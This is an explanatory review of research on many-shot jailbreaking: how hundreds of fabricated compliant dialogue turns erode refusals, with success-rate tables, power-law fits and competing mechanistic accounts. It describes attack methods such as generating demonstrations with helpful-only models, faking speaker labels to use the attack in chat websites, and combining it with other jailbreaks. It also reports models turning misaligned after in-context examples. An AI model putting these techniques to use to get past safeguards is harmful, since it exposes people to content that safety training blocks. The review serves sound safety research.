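Extra defences did little to protect Llama 2 against eight optimised demonstrations. A perplexity filter left the attack success rate at 96%, as expected for readable text. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a prompt to disrupt attacks like GCG, still let through at least 80% of attacks.

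### Small models and short prompts

Almost all of this evidence came from open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and it was unclear what it implied for larger ones. Brown and colleagues had found that larger models often gain more from demonstrations, which would make them easier to attack this way, but larger commercial models may also have had more thorough safety training, which would make them harder to attack. The few results on closed models were mixed. One or two optimised demonstrations jailbroke GPT-4, while Anil and colleagues found that five plain ones did not work at all on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time.

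It was also risky to generalise from one model family to another. With ten demonstrations, three models of similar size had success rates of 5%, 64% and 100%. Zheng and colleagues tested only the smaller models in each family, citing an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that success rates were stable within a family but varied widely between families. If that holds for demonstrations, a result on Vicuna is weak evidence about Llama, and testing more sizes of Vicuna would not help.

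No one yet knew how far success rates would rise with more demonstrations. The rate against Vicuna was still rising when Wei and colleagues stopped at ten demonstrations, and the rate against Llama 2 had only just risen above zero. Zheng and colleagues focused on open models with context windows of at most 8,192 tokens. Llama 2's window held 4,096, too few for hundreds of full-length answers.

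## What changes when the demonstrations number in the hundreds?

During 2023, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to ten million, so a prompt could hold hundreds of demonstrations instead of ten. Anil and colleagues tested how this affects refusals, mainly on Claude 2.0. They found that an attack that fails with a few demonstrations can succeed most of the time with a few hundred, and that its effectiveness increases along a curve regular enough to forecast.

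### From five demonstrations to 256

Writing hundreds of harmful answers by hand is slow, so Anil and colleagues generated them with a "helpful-only" language model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They note that an attacker could use an open model of the same kind. They then shuffled the question-and-answer pairs and built prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens.

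The researchers ran three tests. In the first, they made harmful requests in four categories based on the usage policies of large AI developers. In the second, they asked yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy and counted the answers a psychopath would give. In the third, they asked harmless questions, such as ones about Cantonese opera, and counted the replies that insulted the user. Claude 2.0 itself judged the responses to the harmful requests, and its judgments matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses.

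The success rates on the harmful requests were close to zero up to eight demonstrations and then climbed steeply.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues conclude that the attack does not work at all with five demonstrations and works consistently with 256. Claude 2.0 still refused most of the violent or hateful requests with 205 demonstrations, so "consistently" does not mean every time. But the attack's success rates were still rising at that point, with no sign of a plateau.

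The number of demonstrations an attacker needs also depends on the behaviour. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in half of its replies after about eight demonstrations, and in more than 90% after 256.

A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best earlier attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0 had a 2% success rate. The two figures come from different judges, but the judge for the many-shot attack was usually stricter when they disagreed, so the difference in judges probably doesn't explain the gap. Combining the demonstrations with other jailbreaks raised the success rate to about 40%.

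### Other models and other topics

Anil and colleagues used the psychopathy questions to compare five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five give the psychopathic answer almost every time, so the weakness is not limited to one developer's training. The result shows less clearly that 128 demonstrations would also have made GPT-4 give dangerous instructions, because a yes-or-no answer about personality is only one word long and harms nobody.

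An attacker who wants forbidden information usually has no examples of it to put in the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested whether this matters by asking for help with deception after demonstrations on other subjects. The attack failed when all the demonstrations concerned discrimination, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with demonstrations of deception. For most other target categories, leaving out the matching demonstrations reduced the success rate, but the rate still rose steadily as the prompt grew longer.

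Varied demonstrations might help a jailbreak because they suggest a broader pattern. After 50 couplets about bees, for example, a model could reasonably infer that it should answer questions about bees in verse. If the 50 couplets also covered eggs, the sky and train timetables, the model would more likely infer that it should answer everything in verse, including a question about tulips. Wei and colleagues had already reused one set of harmful demonstrations across different requests. Anil and colleagues' result suggests that such a set has to be varied, and they speculate that a long and varied enough prompt could serve as a "universal" jailbreak.

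Later evidence on variety is mixed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama and Qwen models and found no consistent advantage for varied topics over single ones. They suggest the source of the demonstrations may explain the difference from the earlier result, because they took theirs from public datasets while Anil and colleagues generated new ones. The prompts in the 2025 study also opened with a jailbreak instruction, which may have had some of the effect that variety has in a prompt without one.

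### Why the attack normally needs an API

The standard version of the attack requires access to an API, through which a programmer's software can send a model requests that include invented assistant turns. Anil and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT and Claude.ai websites don't let users insert such turns.

On a website, an attacker has to type the dialogue into one message with made-up speaker labels, but unusual labels did not stop the attack on Claude 2.0. When Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the attack seemed to become slightly more effective. They suggest that safety training had not covered such formats. They also replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", and examined a model's internal activity. Over the first few exchanges, its activity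 at these words grew similar to its activity at the real labels, so the model was identifying the speakers from context.

Ackerman and Panickssery found the opposite on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model. With 48 demonstrations, their judges rated about 45% of its replies to one set of harmful requests as inappropriate when the role markers were real, and 1% when they were made up. They suspect the model was too weak to make sense of unfamiliar markers. If so, a more capable model would be easier to attack from a website.

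### The power law

A success rate of 0% can hide large differences, as Xhonneux and colleagues had shown with the Llama models. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigns to a harmful answer prepared in advance. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, which is lower when the answer is more likely. A value of 8 corresponds to a probability of about 0.03%, 2 to about 14%, and 1 to about 37%. Averaged over many target queries, it follows the formula

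average negative log-probability = C·n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of demonstrations. C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, and α sets how quickly further demonstrations make it likelier. K is a floor that the value approaches but never goes below, however long the prompt becomes. A relationship in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another is called a power law. When K is 0, plotting it with logarithmic scales on both axes gives a straight line, so Anil and colleagues refer to C as the intercept and α as the slope.

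If K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 8, the value is 8 divided by the square root of n, which falls to 1 at 64 demonstrations. The table compares this case with two others, one with C doubled and one with α halved.

| Demonstrations (n) | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

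If C doubles, the attacker needs 256 demonstrations instead of 64 to bring the value down to 1. If α halves instead, the attacker needs 4,096. In general, reaching a value L takes n = (C/L)^(1/α) demonstrations. Doubling C multiplies that number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5. Halving α squares the number needed (here, 64² = 4,096).

The formula predicts the probability of one exact wording, not the attack success rate. On the insults test, the average negative log-probability was above 100 even with some demonstrations in the prompt, so the model was almost certain not to produce the exact insult the researchers had prepared. It could still insult the user in many other ways, and it often did. The curve shows how fast an attack gains strength, but measuring its success rate requires sampling replies and judging them.

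The simple formula is also undefined for a prompt without demonstrations, because it grows without limit as n approaches zero. Anil and colleagues tried a variant, C(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K, where n₀ is another constant. This variant is finite at n = 0, and it fit the results on the psychopathy questions well even for small n.

### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues found power laws on six tests unrelated to safety, including trivia and logic questions. Jailbreaks follow the same kind of curve, so the same mechanism may well produce both, although different processes can produce similar curves. If the mechanism is shared, the attack would be hard to remove without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples, which users want.

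Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, because their α was larger. Anil and colleagues warned that the attack might therefore work better on future models. Their appendix also covers an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters. There, a single α fitted all sizes on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and size changed only the floor. Larger models therefore learn faster from demonstrations on some tasks but not all.

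### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues measured C and α at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their most important finding is that C rose while α hardly changed. Harmful answers therefore became less likely when the prompt contained few demonstrations, but each further demonstration remained about as effective as before.

The worked example shows that a short test can mislead. Suppose training raises C from 8 to 16 and leaves α at 0.5. With one demonstration, the probability of the harmful answer falls from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 9 million. A tester who tried only short prompts would conclude that training had almost solved the problem. But an attacker could restore the old probability by using four demonstrations instead of one, and an attack that used to need 64 demonstrations would now need 256.

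Raising C can still be worthwhile. In this example, each doubling of C quadruples the number of demonstrations the attack needs, so five doublings would raise it from 64 to about 65,000, which few context windows could hold. Anil and colleagues accept that this kind of training might be enough for a model with a limited window. They also write that current training is sufficient against the short version of the attack but fails against the long one. Their claim about the short version fits their results with plain demonstrations on Claude 2.0, but not Zheng and colleagues' success against Llama 2 with four optimised ones.

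Their experiments also show why a high C does not reliably stop the attack. Adding a second jailbreak to the demonstrations made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length they tested, which lowers C again and shortens the prompt an attacker needs. They argue that developers would have to reduce α or raise K, the floor, for lasting protection. Training on examples of the attack did neither in their experiments, although Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope on Llama 3.1 with different training examples.

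*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) independently supports the basic finding. Its formula separates how likely a behaviour is without examples from how quickly examples change that likelihood, much as C and α do. The paper compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one from before and one from after Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start, but enough demonstrations led both versions to continue the harmful pattern.

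Arora and colleagues also fitted four formulas, including the power law, to results from seven models with between one billion and 405 billion parameters. Most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Forecasts for prompts much longer than those tested depend on the power law being the right formula, but the claim that training changes the starting point more than the rate of learning does not.

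### Results on newer models

Ackerman and Panickssery replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 48 demonstrations. Their prompts stayed within 8,192 tokens, a small part of the 128,000 the model accepts. Insults were again much easier to obtain than harmful answers. With four demonstrations, their judges found 42% of replies on the insults test inappropriate, compared with 4% to 7% on one set of harmful requests. The insults figure rose to about 96% with 48 demonstrations.

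The success rate on the same model stops rising with still longer prompts. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) tested five open models with up to 128 demonstrations. They compared the plain attack with their own version, which changes the dialogue around the demonstrations and uses an automated search to choose the mix of topics. For the results on Llama 3.1 8B, which cover the 520 requests in AdvBench, they counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked.

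| Demonstrations in the prompt | Plain many-shot attack | PANDAS |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3% | 20% |
| 16 | 16% | 43% |
| 32 | 32% | 61% |
| 64 | 45% | 74% |
| 128 | 42% | 58% |

The improved version did better with 16 demonstrations than the plain version did with 128, except where the two differed by less than a point. The quality of the demonstrations therefore still matters when there are many, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiments with a few. Their order seems to matter less than in short prompts, since Ma and colleagues report that a successful long prompt usually kept working after they shuffled its demonstrations.

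Both versions of the attack peaked at 64 demonstrations. Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. A model with eight billion parameters may accept a very long prompt without being able to use all of it. Meta also trained Llama 3.1 specifically against long-context attacks, and if its training examples contained a particular number of demonstrations, the model might resist prompts of about that length better than shorter ones. The experiment cannot distinguish between them, but the first has some support from Arora and colleagues, who left the last tenth of each context window out of their analysis because many models performed worse there.

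The peak is consistent with the replication, which stopped at 48 demonstrations, but it shows that a curve fitted to short prompts can fail to predict results for longer ones. Results differed for the other models in the PANDAS study. On AdvBench, the plain attack's success rate against GLM-4-9B was 34% with eight demonstrations and 33% with 128. Against Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose only from 3% to 11%.

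Kim and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the prompt's total length rather than the number of demonstrations. They compared prompts of up to 128,000 tokens filled with either a few long demonstrations or many short ones. As prompts grew, success rose to an early peak at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, declined, and recovered near the limit of the context window. Long stretches of harmless text could also weaken refusals.

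These results come from prompts that included a jailbreak instruction. With a harmless instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The early peak may therefore be due more to the instruction than to the demonstrations. Prompts with more demonstrations are also normally longer, so a test that varies only the number of demonstrations cannot separate the effect of number from that of length.

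The plain attack is much less successful on larger commercial models from 2024 and 2025 than it was on Claude 2.0. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports success rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 demonstrations. That number of demonstrations may be wrong, because the same table lists rates for two open models that the paper's text attributes to prompts with 64 and 256. With 256 demonstrations, the rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3, and both had risen as the prompts grew longer. This is consistent with developers having raised C and left α unchanged, but a smaller α could equally explain a slow rise from a low level. Telling the two apart would require the probabilities the models assign to harmful answers, not just success rates.

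## Why do demonstrations weaken a refusal?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The Bayesian account is that a model behaves as if it were inferring what kind of assistant it is, and examples of compliance count as evidence that it answers everything. The copying account is that components of the network repeat patterns from earlier in the text. The conflict account is that training teaches a model both to follow its context and to refuse harmful requests, and demonstrations bring these two habits into conflict. All three could be partly true, but they predict different effects from harmless or meaningless examples, and experiments with such examples have produced results that are hard to reconcile with each of them.

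### What kind of document is this?

The Bayesian account began as a theory of ordinary few-shot prompting. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that most documents keep to one subject and form. A model therefore predicts the next word better if it identifies the kind of document early. Short biographies, for example, usually give a name and then a nationality. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

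Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that the examples share a concept. The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

In Bayesian inference, each further example raises the probability of the concepts that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. After enough examples, one concept has nearly all the probability. On this view, the model uses the prompt only to select a concept it had already learned.

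Few-shot prompts don't look like training documents. A real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for example. Xie and colleagues prove that the selection still works if each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. Their proof covers text from hidden Markov models, which are simple random generators that produce text far less varied than the web's.

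Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to safety in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. If the badly behaved component has any weight, and its sentences remain distinguishable from the other's, then some prompt exists that makes the model behave like that component. The smaller the weight, the longer the prompt must be. A safety instruction at the start of the prompt only increases the length required.

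This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It guarantees that a prompt exists, but that prompt could be too long for the context window. It also does not apply to a model whose training has removed the behaviour completely, if that is possible.

### Deriving the odds of a harmful answer

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 framework turns this idea into a formula for few-shot jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues assume that a model has a harmful mode, h, and a safe mode, s. Before any demonstrations, the harmful mode has probability λ. Safety training makes λ small, but by assumption never zero. Without context, the model's output is then the mixture

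P(y | x) = λP(y | x, h) + (1 − λ)P(y | x, s)

Now add a context C of k demonstrations. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of the harmful mode:

P(h | C) = λP(C | h) / [λP(C | h) + (1 − λ)P(C | s)]

Here P(C | h) is the probability that the harmful mode would produce those demonstrations. The expression for P(s | C) has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

P(h | C) / P(s | C) = [λ / (1 − λ)] × [P(C | h) / P(C | s)]

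The context is a sequence of demonstrations d₁, …, dₖ, and its probability is the product of their probabilities, each taken given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

L = ln[λ / (1 − λ)] + Σᵢ ln[P(dᵢ | d₁…dᵢ₋₁, h) / P(dᵢ | d₁…dᵢ₋₁, s)]

L is the log-odds of the harmful mode, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to one minus its probability. Safety training sets the first term, which is the starting point. Each term in the sum is the evidence from one demonstration, and is positive when the harmful mode was more likely to produce that demonstration. Converting L back to a probability gives P(h | C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

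The harmful mode may still refuse sometimes, and the safe mode may sometimes slip. If they give a harmful answer to the target query with probabilities pₕ and pₛ, the attack's chance of success is

pₕP(h | C) + pₛP(s | C) = pₛ + (pₕ − pₛ)P(h | C)

Suppose λ is 0.01, pₕ is 0.9 and pₛ is 0.02. Suppose each harmful demonstration adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The log-odds start at ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6.

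| Harmful demonstrations | Log-odds (L) | Probability of harmful mode | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | −3.0 | 5% | 6% |
| 4 | −1.4 | 20% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 55% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 86% | 78% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 97% | 87% |
| 12 | 5.0 | 99% | 89% |

Each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, but the success rate rises unevenly. The first two demonstrations together raise it by three percentage points, and the fifth and sixth together raise it by 31. After ten, the rate has almost reached its ceiling, pₕ.

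A benign demonstration, such as a refusal of a harmful request, is more likely under the safe mode, so it lowers the log-odds. If each one contributes −0.8, adding four to a prompt with eight harmful demonstrations lowers the log-odds from 1.8 to −1.4. The jailbreak's chance of success falls from 78% to 19%, the same as if the prompt contained only four harmful demonstrations. If each contributes only −0.4, the same reduction takes eight benign demonstrations. When harmful and benign demonstrations carry equal weight, a longer prompt is more dangerous if most of its demonstrations are harmful and safer if most are benign.

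An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues gives the number of demonstrations that is certain to be enough in a model of this kind:

k ≥ (1/Δ) × [ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)]

Δ is the least evidence that any demonstration provides, and ε is how close the model's expected harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, has to come to that of the harmful mode. With λ = 0.01, Δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, ten demonstrations are enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/λ, so if developers make the harmful mode ten times less likely, the attacker needs only about three more demonstrations.

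For demonstrations of refusal, ln(1/(1 − λ)) replaces ln(1/λ). This term is almost zero for a safety-trained model, so four demonstrations are enough in the same example. Wei and colleagues use this to explain why their defence needed fewer demonstrations than their attack. However, the theorem assumes that the prompt contains no harmful demonstrations. If it already has ten, the refusals would have to cancel those as well.

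Two of the theorem's assumptions are simplifications. The first is that, within a mode, earlier conversation does not affect the answer, which would leave the model unable to handle a follow-up question. The second is that any given request is equally likely to come with either mode, so only the response counts as evidence of the mode. This assumption matters for prompts that contain ordinary questions.

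### Does the evidence really add up?

Demonstrations on the same subject partly repeat each other, so Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty for each pair of similar ones. In the worked example, suppose the penalty is 0.05 for a pair on the same subject and zero for any other pair. Eight demonstrations on one subject form 28 pairs, so the penalties total 1.4 and leave the harmful mode at 60%. Eight spread evenly over four subjects form only four same-subject pairs, so the penalties total 0.2 and leave the harmful mode at 83%.

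This penalty can explain why varied demonstrations often work better in short prompts, but it fails in long ones because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of demonstrations. With these figures, 33 demonstrations on one subject would carry no net evidence, and any more would make the model safer. Kim and colleagues did see success rates fall as they added harmful demonstrations. But they also found that the rates recovered near the limit of the context window, and that the pattern was much the same whether the demonstrations covered one subject or many, neither of which the penalty predicts.

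The simple sum also overstates the effect of long prompts. If every demonstration contributed 0.8, a hundred of them would make the harmful mode nearly certain, whereas the power law that Anil and colleagues measured implies a much slower rise. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by making the total evidence grow as a power of the number of demonstrations, with an exponent below one. If the evidence in the worked example were 0.8 times the square root of that number, the harmful mode would become the more likely one after 33 demonstrations instead of six.

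Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, giving it up to 128 demonstrations of yes-or-no answers that fit a personality such as a psychopath's. They also steered the model, which means changing its internal activations directly. They took the average difference between its activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and added a multiple of that difference while the model ran. If demonstrations supply evidence and steering changes the starting point, their effects should add on the log-odds scale.

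Within a moderate range of steering strengths, the formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. This is the best evidence for the Bayesian account, because it shows that the account can correctly predict the effect of intervening inside the network. However, the result comes from one-word answers averaged over many questions, and steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini.

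A good fit also doesn't show that a model performs Bayesian inference. Arora and colleagues, who derived their own Bayesian formula, decline to claim this because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted their data equally well. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a more direct objection, the finding that language models violate what statisticians call the martingale property. The finding appears to come from a 2024 paper by Falck, Wang and Holmes. The property requires a forecast to equal the average of the forecasts one expects to give later. For example, a forecaster who expects to give, on average, a 40% chance of rain on Sunday when she updates her forecast tomorrow should already say 40% today.

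Zhang and colleagues looked for the two modes in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. They recorded its activations as it responded under different contexts, then fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. Two clusters scored best (96,813, against 100,323 for three and 100,988 for one) on a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better. However, the activations came from the model's responses, so if those were mostly either refusals or answers, two clusters would appear whether or not a hidden mode had caused them.

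### Copying by attention heads

The copying account is based on attention heads, components found in large numbers in most language models. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings forward information from those with the largest weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a type called an induction head, which responds to repetition. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat on the mat". Olsson and colleagues call this repetition a simple form of few-shot learning, and argue that induction heads also play a major part in more general in-context learning.

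Later researchers tested this by disabling the heads in models given artificial token sequences, which the models could predict only by learning from the context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

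In every demonstration in a jailbreak prompt, the marker that opens the assistant's turn comes just before a compliant answer. When the same marker follows the target query, an induction head should therefore make the opening words of those answers more likely. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' test with shortened answers, in which the model produced the agreeable phrase and then stopped.

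*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) found that a model can copy the format of demonstrations and still refuse a harmful request. The prompts contained 32 compliant answers to harmful requests and 32 to harmless ones, and every answer began with the same words, such as "Answer:". When Llama-3.1-8B refused the harmful target query, it still began with "Answer:" 87% of the time.

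By contrast, when every demonstration opened with a cheerful offer to help, Google's Gemma-4-31B used that opening in 52% of its compliant answers and 0.1% of its refusals. The opening also lowered Gemma's compliance rate by about 20 percentage points, but raised the rates of Llama and another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B.

Copying therefore explains the form of an answer better than the decision to give one. It also can't supply the content, because the answer to a new request isn't in the prompt. In-context learning may not require attention heads, since Xie and colleagues saw it in LSTMs, an older type of network that has none. For ordinary language models, though, the copying and Bayesian accounts could both be right, because induction heads could be part of the machinery that performs something like a Bayesian update.

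### Following the context or following the training

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on bad behaviour in one narrow area starts behaving badly in others. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, found that examples of such narrow behaviour in a prompt can have the same effect without fine-tuning. They gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families these examples, followed by harmless questions on unrelated subjects. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the responses were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Sometimes two examples were enough. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably protect them.

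The target questions were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them. The examples still changed how the models answered, which is hard to explain as copying of earlier wording. The Bayesian account would predict this if the examples make a generally bad assistant more probable. But even in the worst case, at least three-quarters of the responses were unaffected.

Afonin and colleagues prefer the conflict account, in which the aim of being safe competes with the tendency to follow the context. They tested it by adding instructions to the prompt. Telling the models to put safety first reduced misaligned responses, and telling them to put the context first increased them. The experiment doesn't distinguish a conflict from Bayesian inference, which would produce the same result because an instruction to be safe is evidence about what kind of assistant is replying.

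Experiments on a model's internal components give better evidence of a conflict between continuing text and refusing. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) studies a different jailbreak, which exploits a model's tendency to continue text. It reports that disabling some attention heads made the attack succeed more often, while disabling others made it succeed less often. Continuation and refusal therefore depend at least partly on separate components.

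### Harmless text that weakens refusals

Kim and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments showed the importance of prompt length, also varied the prompt's content. They used harmful question-and-answer pairs, harmless pairs, a mixture of the two, continuous prose, and meaningless placeholder text (lorem ipsum). The target queries were 50 clearly harmful requests, chosen because the models refused them without any attack.

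On Llama models, harmless pairs produced a higher attack success rate than harmful ones at every prompt length. Ordinary prose worked better than question-and-answer pairs on the Llama 3.1 models and on the largest Qwen model. On Llama 3.1, even the meaningless filler worked better than harmful demonstrations, and one pair repeated hundreds of times worked better than hundreds of different harmful pairs.

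The two-mode formula cannot explain this. Under the formula, a harmless pair should lower the log-odds of the harmful mode or leave them unchanged, filler should have no effect, and repeating one example should add very little. The copying account cannot explain it either, because filler contains no examples of an assistant complying with a request.

A looser version of the conflict account could still be right. A long stretch of text may weaken the model's tendency to refuse more than its tendency to obey the malicious instruction that opened these prompts. The model would then follow the instruction almost regardless of what the text is about. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models develop a general tendency to respond whatever the content. But when the instruction was harmless, only the longest prompts had much effect, so the filler probably didn't cause the refusals to weaken on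 its own.

Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, and the results fit the Bayesian account. Harmful demonstrations raised the success rate and harmless ones did not. The pattern reversed only after the later training, which included examples meant to protect against many-shot jailbreaks. Plausibly, this training taught the model to treat a long run of harmful demonstrations as a sign of an attack. In Bayesian terms, the model would then need a third mode, in which it detects an attack and refuses. Harmful demonstrations would be evidence for that mode as well, but long harmless prompts would not trigger it.

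### Harmless examples that strengthen refusals

In their main experiment, Dai and Patel tested whether the kind of request the assistant complies with in the demonstrations matters. They mixed compliant answers to harmful requests with helpful answers to ordinary ones, and measured how often four open models failed to refuse when given 1,404 harmful queries. With the total number of demonstrations held fixed, compliance on Llama, OLMo and Gemma generally rose with the share of harmful ones. This rules out the simplest version of the copying account, in which a model just continues a pattern of compliance, because both kinds of demonstration would then have had the same effect.

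Dai and Patel then fixed the number of harmful demonstrations and added harmless ones. The harmless ones made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply with harmful queries. According to the fitted formula, 31 harmless demonstrations roughly halve the odds that Gemma complies, which would reduce a 50% rate to about 33%. They had no detectable effect on OLMo. On GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, they raised compliance slightly, and 31 of them would take a 10% rate to about 11%. Such a small increase is weak evidence, especially since demonstrations of any kind had little effect on this model.

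Llama complied with 34% of the harmful queries when the prompt had no demonstrations. Adding 16 harmful demonstrations and 48 harmless ones lowered that rate by about 10 points, while adding 32 of each raised it by 7 points. If the order of the demonstrations made no difference, the two-mode formula would imply that the counter-evidence from one harmless demonstration is at least a third as strong as the evidence from a harmful one, but no stronger.

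Why a helpful answer to an ordinary question should count against the harmful mode is less obvious, since both modes would answer a question about tulips. If requests are equally likely in either mode, as Wei and colleagues assume, such an exchange isn't evidence for either one, and the result should look like OLMo's. To explain the results for Llama and Gemma, the requests themselves must be evidence of the mode. An assistant that answers harmful requests presumably appears most often in conversations full of them, so a run of ordinary questions would suggest that the assistant is not in the harmful mode. The Bayesian account can explain both results this way, but it didn't predict which models would show which result.

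OLMo's developers released versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could trace its behaviour to particular stages. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless demonstrations increased compliance with harmful queries, as if the model had learned from them to help with any request. The effect vanished after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Arora and colleagues had seen a similar contrast in very small models trained on artificial text. Fine-tuning, at least in modest amounts, mostly changed how likely each behaviour was before any demonstrations, while DPO also changed what the model had learned about the behaviours themselves. A single λ is therefore probably too simple to describe the effects of safety training.

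The order of the demonstrations also mattered. With 32 of each kind, compliance on Llama, OLMo and Gemma was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the target query. Gemma's rate varied by 35 points between the best and worst orders, Llama's by about 19 and OLMo's by about 13. Simply adding up the evidence from each demonstration can't explain this, because the total is the same in any order. Zhang and colleagues' full formula allows a demonstration's evidence to depend on what came before it, but their worked predictions replace this with an average, which removes the effect of order. Copying fits these results better, provided that attention heads give more weight to recent text.

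The two studies also produced conflicting results for Llama 3.1. Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples weakened its refusals more than harmful ones did, while Dai and Patel found that harmless examples strengthened its refusals. Differences in set-up could explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues opened with a malicious instruction, wrote the dialogue as text with "User" and "Assistant" labels, and used up to 128,000 tokens. Dai and Patel gave no such instruction, used real conversation turns, and included at most 128 shortened demonstrations. Running Dai and Patel's mixtures at several lengths, with and without the malicious instruction, would test whether the instruction or the length reverses the effect.

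## How do multimodal models learn from demonstrations that contain images?

A multimodal model continues a few-shot prompt as a single sequence of alternating images and text, just as it would continue a prompt containing only text. Vision-language models learn less reliably from pictures than from text, and in some of them a single correct example causes errors on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly. Researchers have measured this on harmless tasks, such as counting legs and naming colours. The results also matter for jailbreaks, because a few-shot attack can work only if the model uses its demonstrations.

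### Pictures between pieces of text

Li (2025), in *Advancing Multimodal In-Context Learning in Large Vision-Language Models with Task-Aware Demonstrations*, writes each demonstration as an image, a question and a response. For example, the first image in a prompt might show the numbers 2 and 3, with the question "What is the result?" and the response "6". The second image shows 4 and 5, and the response is "20". If the last image shows 3 and 7, the model should answer "21", because the examples multiply the two numbers. The model can't work out that rule from the text alone, so it has to connect each response with the image before it.

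Other patterns can be learned from the text alone. If each photograph comes with a rhyming reply, a model can learn to rhyme without using the photographs. This difference between tasks accounts for much of the conflicting evidence on whether models use the images in their demonstrations.

### Why interleaved training helps

Flamingo lost much of its few-shot ability when its developers left web pages that mixed text and pictures out of its training data. Dos Santos and colleagues found a similar divide when they tested seven models, each with four to nine billion parameters, on writing captions. Models trained on such mixed documents generally improved or held steady as the number of demonstrations grew. Models trained on single captioned pictures got worse, and one of them, LLaVA v1.5, scored zero with eight or more demonstrations.

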